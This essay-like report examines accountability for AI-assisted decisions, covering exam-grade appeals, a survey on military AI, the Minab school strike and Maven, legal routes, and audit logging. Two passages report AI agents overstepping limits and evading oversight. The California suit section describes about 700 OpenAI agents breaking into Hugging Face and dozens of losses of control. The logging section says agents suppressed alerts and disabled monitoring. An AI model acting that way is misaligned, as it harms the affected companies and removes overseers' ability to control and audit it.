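The regulators did little to check individual grades before results day and expected appeals to correct the errors. Universities decided on places that same day, so even a successful appeal could come too late. In July, the Sunday Post's *Students risk missing out on deserved exam results this summer, MPs warn* reported that not every student could use the process for appeals based on discrimination.

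An institution can estimate in advance whether it has enough reviewers to handle appeals. Suppose software helps to decide 10,000 requests for emergency housing, and each appeal takes a reviewer one hour. If 2% of people appeal, ten reviewers working 35 hours a week can finish within a week. If 20% appeal, they need nearly six weeks, and most of the families will have had to find somewhere else by then. The institution could reduce the number of appeals by checking the most surprising decisions before announcing them. The exam regulators could have first checked grades far below the teacher's estimate, which the Office for Statistics Regulation thought were a predictable source of concern.

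An appeal is useful only if people know which facts the decision relied on and can reach someone with the power to change it. During an evacuation there is no time for a hearing, so residents need a fast way to tell the person who approves routes that a recommended road is under water. Complaints about damaged property can go through a slower process. An appeal cannot undo an air strike, so people near possible targets can only correct the facts in advance. In some wars, aid organisations already send armies the locations of hospitals for this reason. An army that accepts these reports also needs to make sure they reach its target database.

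### What people in nine countries say they accept

Surveys that show public support for military AI might reassure governments. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Between 28 January and 2 March 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked members of its online panel to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table gives the average ratings in three of the countries.

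| Use of AI | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
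| Finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

In every country, people gave the lowest rating to the system that kills without human intervention. Only the British average for that system fell below 4, the middle of the scale. The two lethal uses in which software only identifies targets or suggests attacks averaged above 4 everywhere.

General opinions about AI predicted support better than anything else the researchers measured. Each extra point in people's ratings of AI's benefits to society, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.45 points more support for its military uses. The corresponding figure for willingness to use military force was 0.17. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined, although it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system. People who saw greater risks in AI were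 slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared that rivals would use it. A survey taken at one time can't establish causes, but a scandal over civilian software could plausibly reduce support for military AI.

These answers are weak evidence of consent to any particular system. In Germany, people agreed strongly (6.17 out of 7) that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They still rated the fully autonomous system 4.15, possibly because the question described it as a defence system on a battlefield. The air-strike question left out how often the software was wrong and how long anyone spent checking its output. People might have answered differently if they had pictured a reviewer with 20 seconds for each target.

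The timing also matters because nearly all the fieldwork took place before the war with Iran and the strike on the school at Minab. The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who gave no answer were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons on principle and to see few benefits in AI, so averages based only on those who answered may overstate support. Some people in China may also have been reluctant to criticise their armed forces.

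### Speaking early and consulting beforehand

Warning people early is usually better than waiting for certainty if the message separates what officials know from what they suspect and asks for an action that is easy to reverse. Waiting avoids false alarms but leaves people less time to act. If a city thinks a dam has a 10% chance of failing, it can ask people to pack and charge their phones, then order them to leave if the risk rises. It should move faster if evacuation would take three hours and the water would arrive in two. Early messages will sometimes be wrong, so the city needs a correction ready before it sends the first one.

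Officials have less reason to speak early about causes. In the first hour they can often say that a hospital's system has failed, but not whether AI was responsible. If they guess and then change their account, people may doubt the next instruction as well. It is better to say that the cause is unknown and name a time for the next update, even if that update contains nothing new.

Many uses of a machine are foreseeable, and people can object to them while officials still have time to make changes. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, officials can often only explain a decision afterwards. Ofqual's experience suggests that early consultation should cover results as well as principles. A city could show residents 20 hypothetical floods, with the streets the software would evacuate first and last, and ask which outcomes they would refuse to accept. Residents without cars might notice that every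 route requires one.

Consultation takes time, and the people who turn up may not represent everyone affected. It may also lead the public to reject software that would have saved lives. But a city that learns of an objection before a flood can change the software or prepare another method, while people may ignore its orders if it learns only during the flood.

### The case for military secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information from the public. An enemy who knew which signs a targeting system looks for could hide or fake them, and one who knew how long a check takes could time an attack to exploit the delay. Even admitting an error can help an enemy, for example by revealing which sensors failed.

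These reasons justify withholding much less than armed forces usually do. An enemy gains little from learning that software recommends targets, that a named rank must approve them, or that a separate team rechecks a sample. Citizens need those facts to decide whether to accept the arrangement. A parliamentary committee can examine error rates and checking times in private, although its members can then tell the public only that they are satisfied or worried. To keep a fact secret, the force should have to name the harm that publishing it would cause and set a date for reconsidering the decision. Without such a date, temporary secrecy can easily become permanent, and people will struggle to tell whether it protects soldiers or their commanders' reputations. Because the findings on the Minab strike are unpublished, people may suspect that they are being withheld to protect commanders.

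### When consent is failing

Some AI companies have privately rehearsed for a public backlash, but a government can look for signs of one well before it happens. One sign is a rise in the number of people who switch off emergency alerts after a false alarm, as Americans can do for most alerts on their phones. Another is a fall in the share of residents who follow an evacuation order, particularly if it is concentrated in a few districts. A third is that people begin to wait for a neighbour or a private app to confirm an official message before they act on it.

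The number of appeals is hard to interpret. A sudden increase may mean that the software has got worse or that people have only just learned they can appeal. A very low number may mean that people are satisfied, that they don't know a machine played a part, or that the form is too difficult. Officials can telephone a random sample of people who did not appeal and ask why. If most did not know they could, officials cannot treat the low number as evidence of consent.

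Politicians may also distance themselves from the method. In January 2021 the education secretary promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms" for that year's grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would now avoid statistical models even where these would help. If ministers will defend a system in private but not by name in public, they probably expect to abandon it as soon as people protest. The staff who rely on it should have a fallback ready.

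## Assigning responsibility after a failure

When a machine's advice contributes to a disaster, the victims and anyone trying to prevent the next one want to know who is responsible. That is hard to establish because several people and organisations each controlled one part of the decision. At least five were involved in the strike on the school at Minab.

| Who | What they controlled | Likely defence |
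|---|---|---|
| Supplier (Palantir) | How Maven displays and checks intelligence | The data belonged to the military |
| Data owner (probably the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff) | The entry that labelled the school a military target | Others were supposed to check old entries before using them |
| Operators (targeting staff) | Preparing and reviewing the target | The official database said it was military |
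| Commander | Approving the strike | Staff and lawyers had already passed it |
| Whoever set the pace | The start date and the number of targets | They never saw this target |

Each defence is partly true, and Palantir has already made its own publicly. The Decoder reports that a DIA spokesperson, asked about the agency's databases, referred to the thorough analysis its assigned analysts carry out. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that oversight of Maven has moved several times in the past decade, so even inside the Pentagon it is hard to say which office is responsible for it.

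The people who set the pace are the easiest to overlook, because their names don't appear on any target file. An official who demands a thousand targets in a day makes skipped checks more likely, even if that official has never heard of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January, a month before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

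### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody is responsible for what certain machines do. Andreas Matthias made this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

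Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could make such choices. The commander who sent it out did not choose the victims. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

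The usual reply is that people who choose to deploy an unpredictable system remain answerable for that choice. If a city buys flood software knowing that 1% of the software's recommendations are dangerous, it has accepted that risk on its residents' behalf, even though it cannot predict which recommendations will be dangerous. People can fairly ask why the city accepted the risk and what it did to catch the errors.

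This reply works well for decision-support systems, since a person also approves each recommendation. It works particularly well for Minab, where the fault was an old label in a database, not something unexpected that a machine had learned. Whoever limits a reviewer to 20 seconds per target has plenty of control over the process, even if the reviewer has little.

The reply does not cover every case. Suppose a city tests its software properly, trains its staff and checks every recommendation, and a family still drowns because of an error nobody could reasonably have found. Blaming anyone would be unfair, but the city can still owe the family's relatives an explanation and compensation. Institutions should decide who will provide these before they start using the software.

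### Why blame lands on the nearest operator

In practice, people can often find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the person closest to the machine, who often had little control over it. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

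One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water. Early accounts stressed their mistakes, though the panel had misled them.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 also fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off when the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.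 She had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But accident investigators criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often this happens. Armed forces sometimes blame nobody, as the US Navy did after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. Neither outcome addresses the institution's own choices.

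### What the law could do about Minab

The legal duty to verify a target requires only what is feasible with the time and resources available, so a crew under missile attack may lawfully check very little. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that the planners of the Minab strike had no such excuse, because the site was fixed and recent images of it were available. On this view, failing to check was a violation in itself, separate from hitting the wrong building.

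The missiles' timing may matter too. Accounts differ on whether two or three hit the compound. After the first hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile then struck. If planners fixed all the launches in advance, nobody had a chance to reconsider between strikes.

A violation of this kind does not make anyone a war criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent, and a mistake based on a stale database entry falls well short of that, according to Just Security. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo agrees that neglecting precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks it would be difficult to argue that the targeting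 staff in the Minab case had not at least accepted the risk.

They disagree partly about the standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the Rome Statute is generally read more strictly. Bo's conclusion seems too strong for an officer who simply believed the label, because believing a wrong label is careless but doesn't mean accepting the risk of bombing a school. It better fits anyone who saw an alert that the intelligence was severely out of date but went ahead. Bo wrote in March, before CNN's sources said commanders had done this.

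Under command responsibility, a commander answers for crimes by subordinates that the commander failed to prevent or punish. Just Security considers this unlikely to apply unless someone had specifically warned commanders about the building. The statute is somewhat stricter on military commanders, who can be liable if they should have known about the crimes. The larger obstacle is that a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If no subordinate meant to hit a school, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. In any case, the United States and Iran have not joined the court.

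The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how responsibility can be lost when one organisation relies on another. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew were not to blame, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

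Just Security regards dereliction of duty under Article 92 of American military law as the most realistic charge for Minab. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that they intended to hit a school. Article 92 covers only people in uniform, which excludes Hegseth, Palantir's engineers and any civilian analyst who maintained the database. The easiest person to convict might be a mid-level officer who failed to update the database entry, and a trial of that officer alone would be a good example of what Elish describes.

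**State responsibility** does not require finding a guilty individual. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation for a violation, whichever officer was at fault. This suits a failure with many contributors, but the victims' government has to find a court that can hear the claim. After the Vincennes disaster, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. They settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. Iran had based its case partly on a treaty that the United States has since left.

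Iran is now trying national courts. *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, reported on 22 November that the government had sent evidence to courts in five countries. An Iranian vice-president said that some of the cases had begun and officials were still registering others, according to the Serbian report *Iran pokrenuo pravne postupke u SAD i četiri evropske zemlje zbog napada* (2026). PressTV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) describes bereaved families testifying at a first civil hearing in Tehran. These cases may create a public record of the testimony. They are less likely to win compensation, because courts in one country generally refuse to hear claims over what another country's forces did in war, and the US government would probably ignore a judgment from a Tehran court.

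**Supplier liability** looks weak here because of a ruling on the Vincennes shootdown. Relatives of people killed on the airliner sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). American law bars suits over the military's combat activities, and the court held that military suppliers were protected too. Families who sued Palantir would have to overcome that ruling, then show that the software was at fault rather than the data.

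Suppliers of civilian software have less protection. A 2024 EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A resident injured by defective flood software could claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, but she would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Buyers can simplify such disputes by stating in the contract who checks the age of the data.

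In **public-law review**, courts decide whether officials acted within their powers. In December the National Iranian American Council and eight bereaved Iranians asked a federal court to rule that President Trump had violated the Constitution by attacking Iran without Congress's approval, according to Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* (2026). American judges have usually avoided ruling on such questions. Even if the plaintiffs won, the ruling would establish who may start a war but would reveal little about who should have checked a building.

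This route is more useful against civilian agencies. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully. One reason was that the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The supplier had kept details of the training data secret, but the judges did not accept that as an excuse. A ruling like this can't compensate many people, but it makes the agency that uses a system responsible for checking it.

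### The inquiry that nobody outside has read

The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN. On 26 November O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings, and it appears not to have done so since.

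Members of Congress have pressed all year for the Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report (Associated Press, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but that deadline also passed.

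House members complained in a letter to Hegseth on 8 October that the department had neither acknowledged responsibility nor released anything (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). They also wrote that in another strike, on 1 September, an American bomb had reportedly missed its target and killed five civilians at a wedding in Kuhestak. They added that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had required the Pentagon to maintain, had shrunk from more than thirty staff to seven.

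A week later Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, and that it had been almost finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeats the claim, which rests on unnamed sources, but 3 November has passed and the report was not published by then. If the account is correct, the delay had more to do with the elections than with secrecy or unfinished work.

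The delay matters more because the president initially blamed Iran. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and several UN experts have called for an independent investigation, and their case is strong. Even if its report were honest, the Pentagon would be judging its own commanders while its head had reasons to avoid embarrassment.

Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links this to the company's prospects in a divided Washington. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and therefore don't get them. If he is right, armed forces that buy a product without these features share the blame for their absence.

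### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The case concerns agents that acted alone rather than advising people, but it tests in a civil court whether a company is liable for behaviour that nobody there ordered.

According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in an intrusion lasting roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal category for interference with rights shared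 by a whole community.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The court must decide whether OpenAI's public statements were deceptive. The gap between 80 and 27 looks damaging, though much depends on what each figure counts and what OpenAI had promised to disclose. The nuisance claim is less certain. The agents broke into one company and reached five customer datasets, and the state must persuade the court that this, or the risk of something worse, affects the public's rights. If the state wins, the court must also decide whether the danger continues, since OpenAI has changed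 its testing.

Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a violation for each of a million people who saw a misleading statement, the maximum would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants restitution, the surrender of profits and binding orders, which may matter more than either sum.

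Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the case raises the difficulty Matthias described. California argues that poor security made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A company can know that it should contain its agents without predicting exactly how they will break out. If the court accepts the state's argument, the responsibility gap will become much narrower in California, at least for companies that had warnings.

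### Finding fault and finding causes

Aviation investigators try to find out what would prevent the next crash, whereas courts decide who broke a rule. Under international rules, investigators should not apportion blame, and they should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the airlines and of the regulator. It can demand the flight recorders, brings the manufacturer's engineers into the investigation, and publishes its conclusions. Nobody may use its official report as evidence in a suit for damages.

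Leaving blame aside has a practical purpose, because a pilot who expects prosecution will say little about having misread a display, and the display will not be fixed. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Finding fault, by contrast, requires a clear duty, evidence strong enough to justify punishment, a right to a defence, and a court with power over the people involved. It is slower and usually focuses on an individual. But an institution can't do without it. If commanders really bypassed warnings for "expediency" and the report only recommended better software, other commanders would conclude that they could do the same.

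It is probably best to run both a confidential safety inquiry and a disciplinary investigation, and to keep them separate. The US Air Force already does this after serious aircraft accidents. A safety board takes statements in confidence, and a separate accident board gathers evidence that may become public or support discipline. Both can use the physical evidence and the logs, but only the safety board gets the confidential statements. The Pentagon could investigate mistaken strikes in the same way, with an outside body in charge of the safety inquiry. That inquiry would still have to publish its findings, with secret details removed, because it can keep witness statements confidential without hiding the causes.

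Aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft type while investigators work, as they did with the 737 MAX. In *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson argues that the Pentagon has no comparable rule for AI systems. He wants grave civilian harm to trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. In March, soon after the Minab strike, the Pentagon gave Maven long-term status as a "program of record". Pausing only strikes on fixed sites whose evidence is out of date would address the known fault and disrupt operations much less than pausing a whole targeting system, which is a lot to ask during a war.

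### What to write down

None of these inquiries can get far without records, because an investigator can't determine what part a machine played if nobody recorded that it was used. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that the US military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific air strikes.

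For each decision, an institution should keep the recommendation exactly as it appeared on screen, the software's version number, the data behind the recommendation, and the date when somebody last observed each fact. It should also record how long each reviewer had the case open, who approved it, who overrode any block, and every objection with its answer. Instructions about how fast to work belong in the same file, although they are usually in somebody's email.

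Software can record most of this automatically, and its records are more reliable than memory, as the Vincennes tapes showed. The log should be stored where neither the staff nor the software can alter it, with a copy at another organisation. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so tampering by software is a practical concern. Bo mentions blockchain-based audit trails, which make later changes detectable, but a simpler system will do if an outsider holds the copy.

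The following log is invented. A city's flood software recommends that 400 residents leave by Mill Road, which passes through an underpass.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 13:55:00 | The operations director tells the duty officer to clear all 30 waiting cases by 14:30 |
| 14:10:00 | Version 4.2 recommends Mill Road and gives 14:40 as the latest time for an order |
| 14:10:00 | Data used: river level from 14:05, camera image of the underpass from 12:50, list of closed roads from 11 days ago |
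| 14:10:05 | The software blocks approval, because the image is 80 minutes old and the limit is 60 |
| 14:12:00 | A road engineer objects that the underpass pump failed this morning |
| 14:13:10 | The shift supervisor lifts the block and gives the reason as "queue" |
| 14:13:20 | The duty officer opens the case. The screen shows the map and river level but not the objection |
| 14:14:00 | The duty officer approves |
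| 14:41:00 | Police report a bus trapped in the flooded underpass, with two people dead |

If the city had kept only the log entry for 14:14, the inquiry would start with a duty officer who approved a fatal route after looking at it for 40 seconds. With the full log, the inquiry can also consider other people's part in the failure. The director had allowed an average of 70 seconds for each case, though this one could have waited another 26 minutes. The supervisor lifted a block that was working properly, 70 seconds after the engineer had objected. Whoever designed or configured the screen let an approver open a case without seeing an objection to it. The roads department had not updated its list for 11 days.

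An investigator could then run version 4.2 again with the pump failure added to its data. If it recommended another road, the missing fact was decisive, but if it still recommended Mill Road, the supplier would have more to explain. She could also check the log for the rest of the afternoon. If the supervisor lifted 22 of 25 blocks, lifting them was the unit's normal practice, and managers could have seen this in the same log.

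Investigators still could not tell from the log whether the duty officer would have stopped the order after reading the objection, or whether the director had been under pressure from the mayor. They would have to ask both people, who would probably answer more freely in a confidential safety inquiry. The log also becomes less useful if managers consult it only to discipline people, because staff soon learn to leave cases open long enough to look careful and to type "reviewed" in every box.

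Managers can test their records before a failure by asking someone who was not there to reconstruct one of last month's decisions from them. If she can't work out in an afternoon what the machine recommended, how old its evidence was and who had doubts, an inquiry will not be able to either. Managers should also check who was disciplined after past failures. If it was always the operator, the institution has probably never investigated the people who set the time operators had to decide.
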